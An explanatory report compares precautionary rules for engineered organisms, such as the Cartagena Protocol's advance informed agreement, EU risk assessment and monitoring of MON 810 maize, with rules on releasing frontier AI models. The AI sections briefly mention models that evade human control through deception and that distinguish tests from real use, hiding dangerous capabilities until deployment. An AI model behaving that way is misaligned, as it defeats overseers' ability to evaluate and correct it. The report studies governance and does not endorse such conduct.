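# What precautionary regimes for engineered organisms show about governing model releases

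## What are engineered organisms, frontier models and precautionary rules?

Since the 1990s, governments have decided in advance whether farmers may plant genetically engineered crops and whether traders may move them across borders. Negotiators adopted the main treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in January 2000. Countries make most individual decisions through their own approval systems, and World Trade Organization agreements limit how far they may go in keeping products out. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) began to require the same kind of decision. Companies that build the most capable AI models have to choose whether, when and to whom to release them, and governments in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere now constrain that choice.

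### Living modified organisms

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* covers living modified organisms (LMOs), which Article 3 defines as living organisms with "a novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". "Living" covers anything that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile plants, so a maize kernel counts but the starch from it does not. "Modern biotechnology" means either working on DNA or RNA outside the organism, as in splicing a gene into a cell, or fusing cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and it must not be one that traditional breeders use. A breeder who gets the same trait by crossing and selecting plants has therefore not made an LMO. Lawyers call the feature that brings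 something under a rule its trigger, and here the trigger is largely how someone made the organism. European and most national laws use the term genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are largely the same things.

Pest-resistant Bt maize, for example, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that lets the plant make a protein that kills certain caterpillars, including the kind that bores into maize stems. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Cartagena Protocol* (2010) lists possible harms, including damage to insects other than the pest, a crop that turns weedy or passes its new genes to wild relatives, and an inserted gene that stops working or moves to another host.

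Such a plant usually reaches farmers in stages. It begins in contained use, which under the Protocol means work inside a facility with specific measures that effectively limit the organism's contact with, and impact on, the outside environment. A locked greenhouse is typical. Researchers then run field trials, growing the plant outdoors on small plots for a limited time, commonly at a distance from other maize, to see how it responds to weather, soil and insects. After commercial release, anyone may buy the seed, and wind and trade spread the pollen and grain. Each stage yields evidence that the previous one could not because it exposes more of the world to the plant, and only growing the crop across a continent can fully test how it behaves at that scale.

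### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

In this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included letting a non-expert design a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

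They chose the word "could" because most of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. As a starting point, they suggested identifying such models by the computing power used in training, though they added that better data and algorithms can reach the same performance with less. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to serve as law, and each law since has drawn the line differently. Models are harder to classify than organisms. A laboratory notebook is enough to establish whether a plant is an LMO, but whether a model belongs to the frontier depends on what other models can do that year, and perhaps on abilities that nobody has yet measured.

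Model release means making a model available outside its developer, and it can be limited or broad. Before release, a model is in internal use, run only by the developer's own staff and systems. The developer may then open it to selected partners. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to a handful of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak. At first the companies chose the partners themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted a new model at the US administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its own strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

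A hosted service is open to the paying or general public, but the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send text through a website or a programming interface and get text back. After release, the developer can still monitor use, cut off an abusive customer, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls among others.

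In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights themselves and loses all of those controls over each copy that someone downloads. Strangers can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and share the result without the developer's knowledge. The same freedom brings the benefits of open release, because people can run the model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, or audit it without asking permission. The websites that distribute weights still have some control, since they can check who their customers are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats those platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining sources of control. It also describes staged release, about the closest the AI industry comes to a field trial, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches what happens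 at each step.

### Precaution, weak and strong

A precautionary rule allows or requires a government to restrict something before anyone has proved harm. The standard formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Cartagena Protocol builds on this principle in its clauses on import decisions.

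Principle 15 states the weak form of precaution, which is narrower than the principle's reputation suggests. It bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats, but it doesn't require any particular measure.

The usual example of the strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The resulting statement, published by the organisers as the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops the requirement that the threat be serious or irreversible and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, went further in 2002, telling a US Senate subcommittee that decisions should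 block an activity that carries a significant but uncertain risk "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Under the strong form, a developer must show that a new product is safe before releasing it.

The weak and strong forms differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company wants to sell pest-resistant maize and nobody knows whether the pollen harms butterflies. Without a precautionary rule, the company can sell the maize unless a regulator proves harm. Under the weak form, the regulator can intervene on incomplete evidence, but it must still identify a credible threat. Under the strong form, the company must produce the evidence before it can sell. If nobody ever studies the pollen, the strong form keeps the maize off the market, while the weak form allows its sale unless the regulator intervenes.

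As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, a reversed burden of proof requires the proponent to show safety up to some threshold, not with certainty, so the rule's effect depends heavily on where the law sets that threshold. A strong rule with a low threshold could easily allow more than a weak rule applied by a cautious regulator. The burden also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety, because a company has a reason to run the studies if it must show safety but may prefer not to if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

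In statistical terms, a regulator can err by holding back a harmless product (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss). Ordinary science guards mainly against false alarms, because a false finding misleads later research. Defenders of precaution argue that regulators should guard mainly against misses, because these can injure people.

Medicines, pesticides and food additives already need approval before sale in Europe. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes such approval as reversing the burden of proof, because the law treats these products as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission declined to make this a general rule. For most other goods, consumers and the associations that represent them must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary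 principle*.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong form. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that it is paralysing because every course of action, including refusal, carries some risk. If a government keeps pest-resistant maize off the market, for instance, farmers may go on spraying insecticide, which has its own dangers, so a principle that forbids all unproven risks would forbid both approving the maize and refusing it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the new and vivid ones. He did not object to the weak form, which he called a truism, though a useful one against lobbyists who demand certainty. Together, these two points form a complaint that Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, attributes to the critics generally: the principle is empty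 or irrational, depending on how one reads it.

The objection is persuasive against strong precaution as a general principle. It is weaker against a particular statute that puts the burden of proof on, say, pesticide makers, because the legislature has already decided which risk to worry about. But such a statute can still obscure what is lost when a product is refused. The Commission tried to guard against this by requiring that precautionary measures be proportionate, rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and be reviewed as the science develops. Whether GMO regulators met these requirements can be checked against the record.

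### Four kinds of rule

Sunstein observed that every regulatory tool has a corresponding precautionary principle, from a duty to inform the public to outright prohibition, so precaution does not dictate which tool to use. Most rules on organisms and models fall into four kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the government does nothing.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
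|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about the product or its risks, or hand it to a regulator | The release goes ahead |
| Notification | Tell a government before the release or shipment | The release goes ahead, sometimes after a waiting period |
| Approval | Apply with evidence and wait for a decision | There is no release |
| Ban | Keep the product off the market | There is no release until someone lifts the ban |

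Labels on genetically modified food are a disclosure rule. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration is a notification rule between states. A country planning something that may do significant environmental harm across a border must warn its neighbours in good time and consult them, but it does not need their permission. Drug licensing is a familiar example of an approval rule. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) points to the long testing that the US Food and Drug Administration requires, with the burden on the developer, but argues that this tradition suits large language models badly and that rules for specific applications would work better. The Commission considered a total ban disproportionate to some potential risks but the only possible response to others.

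The first two kinds leave the burden of proof with the government and give it information to use. Approval moves the burden to the developer. In practice the kinds overlap. Advance informed agreement, the Cartagena Protocol's procedure for the first shipment of an organism meant for release in another country, starts as a notification and ends in a decision. The US arrangements for AI are even harder to classify. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework, still unpublished in October 2026, a de facto licensing system, while a White House official told CNBC in July that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. A request that no company feels able to refuse has much the same effect as a licence, but without the written criteria or right of appeal that usually come with one.

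### When the evidence comes late

This matters more because a government cannot simply wait for harm to appear and then recall the product. With asbestos, the standard example, it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease. The Commission had such cases in mind when it wrote about effects that appear ten or twenty years after exposure, which a government can reduce only at the time of exposure, before there is proof.

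Unlike asbestos, an organism can reproduce. If a modified plant has passed its genes to a wild relative, stopping the sale of seed will not remove them. A published model spreads because people copy it, and no one can recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) includes the developer's inability to revoke access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. How reversible a release is varies in both fields. Maize survives poorly without farmers to sow it, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

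Frontier models have become harder to test before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after deployment. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies imposed this precaution on themselves. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

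Regulators also have less time with models than they had with crops. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability at only a few months, so keeping one company's weights private may not keep the capability private for long. Regulators of organisms have had about three decades to learn where their rules were too strict or too lax. How much of what they learned holds for frontier models? And what would it take for one country to have a real say over a model that a company in another country is about to release?

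## How does a country decide whether to admit an engineered organism?

The Cartagena Protocol has a procedure called advance informed agreement for the first shipment of an organism meant for release, typically seed for planting. Articles 7 to 10 and Article 12 of the treaty set out this procedure (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000).

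### One shipment of seed

If a Brazilian company wants to sell pest-resistant maize seed in a member country where nobody has grown it before, Article 8 requires Brazil to notify that country in writing, or to make the company do so. The notice goes to the competent national authority, the office each member names to handle these decisions. Brazil must also have a law requiring the company's information to be accurate.

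Annex I lists the minimum contents of the notice. The company gives names, addresses, dates and quantities, and describes the maize, the bacterium that supplied the new gene, the technique used to insert it and the resulting trait. It names the regions where maize originated and is most diverse, since wild relatives and old farm varieties there could be harmed the most. It attaches a risk assessment and suggests how to store and handle the seed safely. It also has to disclose whether Brazil itself permits the seed and how other governments responded to any earlier notices, which makes it harder to export seed that is banned at home. The company may mark commercial secrets as confidential, but not the general description of the organism or the summary of the risk assessment.

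If the authority receives the notice on 1 March 2027, it has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it. In the acknowledgement, the authority gives the date of receipt and states whether the notice looks complete and whether the country will follow its own law or the Protocol's decision procedure. By the same date, the authority must also tell the company whether the seed may enter only with written consent or may enter if at least 90 days pass without further word.

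If the country insists on written consent, its decision is due by 26 November, 270 days after receipt. The authority can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information or extend the deadline. Suppose it asks for data on local butterflies on 1 July, and the company takes until 29 September to supply them. Those 90 days do not count, so the deadline moves to 24 February 2028, and the company may have missed a planting season by then. An extension must be for "a defined period of time", but Article 10 sets no maximum, so the 270 days are closer to a target than a limit. Unless the authority approves without conditions, it must give its reasons. It sends the decision to the company and to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's public website for laws, decisions and summaries of risk assessments.

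If the authority never replies, the company may not ship the seed. Under Articles 9 and 10, neither a failure to acknowledge the notice nor a failure to decide implies consent. A shipment can proceed without a reply only if the country has chosen that option in writing. The procedure therefore requires approval, not just notification. This protects countries with few officials, because an exporter gains nothing by sending a long file to an understaffed office. But the exporter cannot force an answer, and a country that cannot process the file cannot admit a seed that its farmers might want.

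### Deciding on incomplete evidence

The importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment, and may require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. Annex III, covered in the next section, sets out how to do one. The assessment will often leave gaps. Under Article 10(6), lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate", to avoid or minimise the harm. Article 11(8) repeats the rule for grain.

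These clauses resemble Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but they aren't limited to serious or irreversible harm or to cost-effective measures. They still allow a government to approve a crop on incomplete evidence, so by themselves they are a weak form of precaution with a low threshold. Combined with the silence rule and the power to charge the exporter for the assessment, they work much more like the strong form.

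It is less clear how far a government may go. Article 16 provides that countries shall impose measures based on risk assessment "to the extent necessary" to prevent adverse effects within their territory. A cautious government can read this as a duty to act, while an exporter can read it as a limit on those measures. The negotiators did not settle which reading is right.

Article 26 also lets countries weigh socio-economic considerations, but only those that arise from the organism's impact on biodiversity, especially biodiversity's value to indigenous and local communities. Countries must still meet their other international obligations. A government could count the loss to villages that depend on traditional maize varieties if modified pollen altered those varieties. It would have a harder time using Article 26 to protect its seed companies from a cheaper competitor.

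Under Article 12, a country may change any decision at any time in light of new scientific information about harm, as long as it informs earlier notifiers and the Clearing-House within 30 days and explains why. An exporter can only ask for a review, on the grounds that circumstances have changed or new evidence has appeared, and the country must reply with reasons within 90 days. The Protocol sets no date by which a country that refused for lack of evidence must reconsider.

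Countries can also waive most of this. Under Article 13, a member can announce through the Clearing-House that certain imports may arrive at the same time as the notice, or that they are exempt from the procedure. The members can also collectively exempt organisms they judge unlikely to do harm.

### What the procedure leaves out

A good deal of what crosses borders never goes through advance informed agreement.

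| Cargo | What the Protocol requires before the first shipment | If the importing country is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed or other organisms for release into the environment | Notice to the importing country, then a decision | No consent |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | A posting on the Clearing-House by the country that approved the crop | Neither consent nor refusal |
| Organisms for contained use | No advance agreement, if the work meets the importing country's standards | National law applies |
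| Organisms in transit | No advance agreement | National law applies |
| Medicines for people that other international agreements or bodies cover | Nothing, since the Protocol does not apply to their movement | National law applies |

Grain is the most important of these exceptions. Most of the modified maize and soya in world trade goes to feed mills and processing plants, although the grain is alive and would grow if planted. Under Article 11, a country that approves such a crop for its own market must post the decision on the Clearing-House within 15 days, with basic information about the organism. Decisions on field trials are exempt. Other countries then have to notice the posting and decide under their own laws whether to accept the grain. A developing country without such a law may declare that it will decide on the basis of a risk assessment within 270 days.

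An exporter of seed has to contact the importing country, but a country importing grain has to watch a website. The rule on silence is also weaker for grain, because a country that fails to decide has neither agreed nor refused. If that country has no law on grain imports, nothing in the Protocol delays the shipment. A country with a weak administration therefore has less protection against bulk grain than against seed.

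### The bargain of 2000

Countries would not have agreed on a treaty without this split. The Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) exported much of the world's grain and wanted commodities left out. Grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms, and the exporters argued that requiring advance consent for bulk cargoes would slow trade without protecting any ecosystem, since nobody intended to plant the grain. They also wanted import decisions to be based on scientific risk assessment, and they wanted a clause preserving their rights under trade agreements.

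The European Union wanted the treaty to include precaution in its binding articles, where an importing country could rely on it, and to rank no lower than World Trade Organization rules. Most developing countries negotiated together as the Like-Minded Group. They asked for the widest scope, including grain, because a farmer who buys maize as food may well plant some of it. They also pressed for liability rules, funding, training, and attention to social and economic effects.

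The talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when they were due to finish, and the negotiators did not reach agreement until 29 January 2000, in Montreal. The exporters got grain exempted from advance informed agreement. In return, they accepted Article 11, precaution clauses for both seed and grain, and a notice on shipping papers that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The developing countries obtained Article 26 and a promise of help building capacity. The negotiators left liability to a later treaty.

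The negotiators included both positions on trade law in the preamble. They wrote in one sentence that the Protocol does not change any country's existing rights and obligations, and in the next that they did not intend to subordinate it to other agreements. Trade panels later had to consider how much legal weight to give the Protocol in a dispute. By tonnage, the exporters did best, because they exempted most of the trade from prior consent. The importing countries gained a legal basis for refusal that they could use in their own laws. For countries that went on to write such laws, this mattered more than the consent procedure itself.

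### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Of the six Miami Group countries, only Uruguay has since joined the Protocol. The United States cannot join because only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity are eligible, and it signed that convention in 1993 but never ratified it. The Protocol defines an export as a movement from one member to another, so a seed company in Iowa has no duty to notify under Article 8.

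Article 24 requires only that trade between members and non-members be consistent with the treaty's objective, and it allows them to make separate agreements. The importing country can still apply its own law. If that law requires a permit for modified seed, the company from Iowa must apply for one just as the Brazilian company must. If there is no such law, the importing country cannot rely on the exporting government's duty to notify, because the American government never accepted one. Because so much of the trade starts in non-member countries, the importing country's own statute decides most cases.

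### What countries did with it

In 2026 the Protocol had 173 parties, including the European Union, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. The parties' reports suggest that few have used advance informed agreement much.

In *Notification Requirements (Article 8)* (2012), the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) reviewed answers from 143 parties. Only 76 had a law requiring their exporters to notify the importing country. None described any experience of carrying out Article 8 or complained about it. The answers were not entirely reliable. Some of the 84 parties that claimed to have a law on the accuracy of notices had no law requiring the notices.

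CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) gives the most detailed figures, comparing parties' fourth national reports with a baseline from about 2011. Nineteen parties, or 21% of those that answered, had received a notification about organisms for release during the reporting period. Fifteen had taken a decision. Of them, seven reported approving an import with conditions, two approving one without conditions and two prohibiting one. The shares of parties that had received notifications and that had taken decisions had both fallen by 13 or 14 percentage points, most steeply in the mainly western European group. The questionnaire may explain part of the drop, because the earlier version covered experience from any period.

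These are counts of countries, so a government that took fifty decisions appears once, and nobody can derive the number of shipments from them. The Clearing-House's records don't fill this gap. They contained 2,134 decisions in January 2020, up from 650 eight years earlier, and 96% of them had a matching risk assessment. But that total combines decisions on organisms for release with decisions on grain, including approvals of crops for domestic use, so nobody can tell from it how often one country had asked another for consent.

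The numbers are low partly for innocent reasons. The procedure applies only to the first shipment of an organism, and many countries have never received a request to plant a modified crop. Seed companies may also avoid countries where they expect no answer. The national reports do not show whether exporters had given up on a country or nobody had ever approached it. Differences in how countries label their decisions probably don't fully explain the low numbers, because the secretariat's indicator also covered notifications and decisions under national law.

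Reporting has been patchy but is improving. By mid-January 2020, three and a half months after the deadline, 99 of 171 parties had filed a complete fourth report. In the next round, 119 met the deadline of 28 February 2026, and 135, or 78%, had reported by June, according to CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The committee can do little about the rest beyond sending letters, issuing public cautions and inviting them to online meetings. After Papua New Guinea failed to file three reports in a row, the committee proposed an expression of "grave concern". The committee also found that many countries had mentioned illegal or accidental movements in their national reports without posting them on the Clearing-House website, where neighbouring countries would look.

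### Who had the staff to decide

In 2020 figures from the Convention on Biological Diversity, 94% of parties had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% considered the number adequate. About two thirds reported adequate institutional capacity for the administrative work. About six in ten had carried out at least one risk assessment in the period. Of those, a quarter had done a hundred or more, and 29% had done fewer than ten. Only 35% of parties had predictable and reliable funding to build capacity, and regional differences were wide.

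| Region | Parties with all legal and administrative measures in place | Parties whose capacity-building needs had been met |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 100% | 83% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 81% | 13% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 63% | 13% |
| Africa | 30% | 0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 0% |

Governments reported this information about themselves, and it covers only countries that managed to file a report. The actual situation is probably worse, since an office too small to complete a questionnaire is unlikely to be able to assess a modified crop in 270 days.

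The gaps remained in June 2026, when the CBD committee listed 13 parties that had not provided details of a competent national authority, among them Algeria, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, so an exporter would not know where to send a notice. The committee was following 18 countries' plans for putting the required measures in place, and six other countries had repeatedly ignored its requests to draw up a plan. It acknowledged that the technical staff who draft biosafety laws cannot control whether they are adopted.

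### A treaty that worked through national law

The Protocol has done more to prompt national laws than to govern trade directly. Its text is consistent with this, since a country may answer a notice under its own law instead of Article 10, apply its domestic regulations to specific imports under Article 14, and handle grain entirely under domestic rules.

Funding from the Global Environment Facility, which supports environmental projects in developing countries, also contributed to rapid ratification and helped more than 130 countries to develop national biosafety frameworks. Its evaluation office, GEF IEO, reached this conclusion in 2005 after visiting 11 countries, conducting interviews and reviewing 38 completed plans. It also found that the projects had too few resources and that the work in each country was more complicated than expected. Many of the plans did not become working systems.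 Fifteen years later, only 51 of the parties in the secretariat's comparison had all the necessary measures in place, and another 36 had some of them.

Not every biosafety law resulted from the Protocol. The European Community had legislated on the release of modified organisms in 1990, ten years before the treaty, and other rich countries had their own systems. The Protocol's influence is easiest to see in poorer countries, where officials often drafted their first biosafety rules with money and advice provided through the treaty. By 2020, 80 parties in the comparison had at least one law, regulation or set of guidelines specifically on biosafety. That was more than five times the number that had recently made a decision on importing an organism for release.

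## What must a risk assessment show before an organism is released?

The risk assessment behind an import decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol is a structured estimate of what harm a release could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Annex III of the Protocol sets out the method in less than two pages. The European Union's main law on releases, *Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), sets out much the same steps at greater length.

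### From a new trait to a recommendation

The assessor begins by listing the organism's new characteristics that could harm biodiversity or human health where it will live. In pest-resistant maize, the obvious one is the insecticidal protein. The pollen contains some of this protein, so caterpillars of harmless butterflies might be exposed to it by eating pollen that lands on weeds beside the field.

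The assessor then estimates how likely this is, which depends on exposure, including whether the butterflies live near maize and whether their caterpillars feed when the maize sheds pollen. Next, the assessor estimates how serious the harm would be if it occurred. Losing some caterpillars of a common species matters less than the same loss in a species confined to one valley.

The overall risk combines likelihood and consequences. Suppose one caterpillar in ten in a district feeds where the pollen is thick, and one in twenty of those dies. The district would lose one caterpillar in 200, a loss that a common species could probably withstand. Annex III contains no formula or scale, and assessors often lack the data for this calculation, so they tend to use words such as "low" or "negligible".

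Finally, the assessor advises whether the risk is acceptable or can be managed, for example by planting a strip of ordinary maize along the field's edge. If the level of risk is still uncertain, the authority can request more information, impose precautions or monitor the organism after release.

The EU directive reverses two of the steps. The assessor first assumes that the harm will happen and asks how bad it would be, then asks how likely it is. The directive also warns against discounting a possible harm because it seems unlikely. The assessor must consider delayed effects, indirect effects such as changes in how farmers work, and effects that build up across several approvals.

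Assessors work case by case, because the evidence needed depends on the organism, its use and the place. Under Annex III, missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate "a particular level of risk, an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk". A lack of studies on butterflies, for example, is not proof that an organism is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Compared with what?

Ordinary maize has its own risks, so Annex III requires assessors to judge a modified plant against the unmodified plant it came from, called its comparator. Researchers grow the two side by side at several sites and measure nutrients, natural toxins, growth and disease. A statistical difference is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish harm, since conventional varieties also differ from one another.

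The choice of baseline can affect the result of the assessment. The directive requires comparing the plant's use as well as its biology, "under corresponding situations". A pest-resistant maize may be better for butterflies if neighbouring farmers spray their maize with insecticide, but worse if they don't. Some organisms have hardly any baseline. An organism carrying a gene drive, for instance, spreads an engineered trait through a wild population in a way that no familiar version of the organism does.

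### Relaxing containment step by step

Under the directive's step-by-step principle, developers move a GMO from greenhouse to field trial to market by gradually reducing containment and increasing scale. They may take the next step only if the results of earlier steps indicate that it can go ahead. No GMO may reach the market without satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

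The step-by-step principle has less legal force than it appears to, because the legislators put it in the directive's preamble. Von Kries and Winter, in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (2011), concluded that it guides how authorities read the binding articles but is not a separate condition for approval. They still argued that an authority must refuse a release if the applicant could have tested a well-founded concern at an earlier stage, and may not leave that test to monitoring after approval. Austria made the principle binding in national law.

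Von Kries and Winter also found that no rule requires a developer to use each stage to collect the evidence needed for the next. A company can run a field trial to measure yield and then report that it noticed no harm to insects, without having counted any. They considered such blanket statements unacceptable as proof.

Outside Europe, they found that China's regulations required three stages of field testing but set vaguer standards for judging the results. The United States included the precautionary principle only in guidance, and Brazil did not include it at all.

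### The soybean with a Brazil-nut protein

Early testing can work well when the tester knows what to look for. In the early 1990s the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred developed a soybean for animal feed. Soybeans are low in methionine, an amino acid that livestock need, so the company added a gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut. Because some people are severely allergic to Brazil nuts, the company had allergy specialists test the new soybean before any went on sale.

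*Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans* (Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues, 1996) tested blood serum from nine people allergic to Brazil nuts. Antibodies in eight of the samples bound to the Brazil-nut protein added to the soybean. Three people also had skin-prick tests, and all three reacted to the modified soybean and to Brazil nut but not to ordinary soybean. Pioneer, the company that had developed the modified soybean, abandoned it.

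This is the clearest case of an assessment stopping a hazard before it reached the market, but it was an easy one. The gene came from a food already known to cause allergies, and the researchers could find allergic people to test. The nutritionist Marion Nestle pointed this out in an editorial published with the study, and warned that the next case might be less favourable. No one is known to be allergic to most soil bacteria, for example, so a protein from one has to be tested by less direct methods.

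### The dossier on MON 810

MON 810 is a maize engineered to produce Cry1Ab, a Bt toxin that kills the European and Mediterranean corn borers. The European Union authorised it for cultivation in 1998. In 2007 its developer, Monsanto, applied to renew the approval. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on such applications, published its expert panel's opinion in 2009.

| Question | Main evidence | The panel's view in 2009 |
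|---|---|---|
| What did the company insert? | Analysis of the new DNA and the maize DNA around it | One shortened copy of the toxin gene, with no sign of other harmful proteins |
| Is the plant otherwise ordinary maize? | Field trials comparing nutrients and growth | Equivalent, apart from the toxin |
| Could the toxin poison people or cause allergies? | High doses given to mice, breakdown in artificial stomach fluid, comparison with known toxins and allergens | No sign of harm |
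| Does the whole grain harm animals? | Feeding trials, including 90 days in rats | No adverse effects |
| Does the crop harm other wildlife? | Laboratory and field studies, mainly of insects | Low risk, with some doubt about highly sensitive butterflies and moths |
| Will the pests become resistant? | Pest biology and experience with similar crops | A real risk that needs managing |

The panel concluded that the maize was as safe as conventional maize for people and animals, and unlikely to harm the environment if growers took suitable precautions. The last two rows of the table were also the main points in dispute. Eighteen ministers had written to express concern about resistant pests and effects on other species, especially butterflies and moths, according to the minutes of a meeting that EFSA (2009) held before the opinion. In *MON810 renewal*, Testbiotech, a German group critical of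 GMOs, counted 125 pages of comments from national authorities. EFSA printed its replies beside the objections in *Comments and opinions submitted by Member States during the three-month consultation period*.

In 2009, the panel saw no risk of the maize crossing with wild plants because maize had no wild relatives in the EU. That finding is now out of date because the receiving environment has changed, even though the maize is the same. Teosinte, a close relative that can cross with maize, now persists in parts of Spain, mostly within farmed fields. Researchers in Spain and France are studying how readily the two hybridise and how well the hybrids survive.

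### What monitoring found

EU law requires two kinds of monitoring after approval. Case-specific monitoring checks a risk that the assessment identified, while general surveillance looks for unexpected effects. The mix depends on how the organism is used. *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 810 for renewal authorisation* (2024) states that the panel saw no need for case-specific monitoring of MON 810 imported as food and feed. The company reports on trade flows, problems that importers and processors notice, and new scientific studies.

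Corn borers could become resistant to the toxin in the engineered maize, so farmers with more than five hectares of it must plant a refuge of ordinary maize nearby. The method assumes that a pest needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive the high dose of toxin in the plant. The few survivors then mate with the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring, which have only one copy, die when they eat the engineered maize.

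*Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed for EFSA how this worked in Spain and Portugal, where farmers grew about 70,000 hectares of the crop in 2024. In a Spanish survey, 196 of the 204 farmers who grew enough to need a refuge had planted one. It was less clear what happened where many small fields lay close together, because each field could be below the size that requires a refuge even though the cluster as a whole was above it.

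The company's researchers test for resistance by collecting caterpillars from the field and feeding their offspring a dose of toxin that should stop more than 99% of them from moulting. The dose stopped 95.7% of Mediterranean corn borers from Girona, in north-eastern Spain, in 2022, 93.1% in 2023 and 91.8% in 2024. Farmers there had reported unexpected damage in 2021. The maize still worked in the laboratory, where only one of 6,500 Girona larvae moulted after feeding on its leaves. But two larvae that had survived the test dose developed further on the leaves than they should have, and some of their siblings' offspring were also less susceptible. An infection destroyed the colony before the researchers could finish testing it. Messéan and colleagues concluded that resistance may be evolving in the area.

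For the European corn borer, the test dose gave normal results, but the monitoring was too weak to detect resistance early. EFSA wants the monitoring to detect a resistance gene once it makes up 3% of the copies in the population. With random mating, about one insect in 1,100 would then have the two copies it needs to survive (0.03 × 0.03). The researchers aimed to collect 1,000 larvae but found 458, many of which died before breeding, so the gene could have reached 7.8%, or about one resistant insect in 160, without being detected. Messéan and colleagues recommended a more sensitive method, the F2 screen, in which researchers breed siblings with each other so that hidden single copies pair up and can be detected. The company agreed to use the screen for the Mediterranean species from 2025.

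No monitoring report has found unexpected harm to health or the environment in more than two decades of cultivation. But the doubt about sensitive butterflies and moths remains, because the 2024 report had no data on whether growers kept the maize away from protected habitats.

### Who produces the evidence

Under the directive, whoever wants to release a GMO must carry out the risk assessment. EFSA and national authorities review the file and can ask for more information, but the applicant normally commissions and pays for the experiments. There is a good case for charging the applicant rather than taxpayers, since it has the organism and stands to profit from it. But the applicant also has an interest in finding no risks, and it chooses the laboratories and much of the study design. Company-run tests of AI models raise the same concern.

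Applicants may cite existing studies in place of new tests if those studies are reliable and used the same GMO under similar conditions. Von Kries and Winter analysed a number of EU dossiers and reported that applicants often failed to meet these requirements. Germany's federal nature conservation agency funded their analysis.

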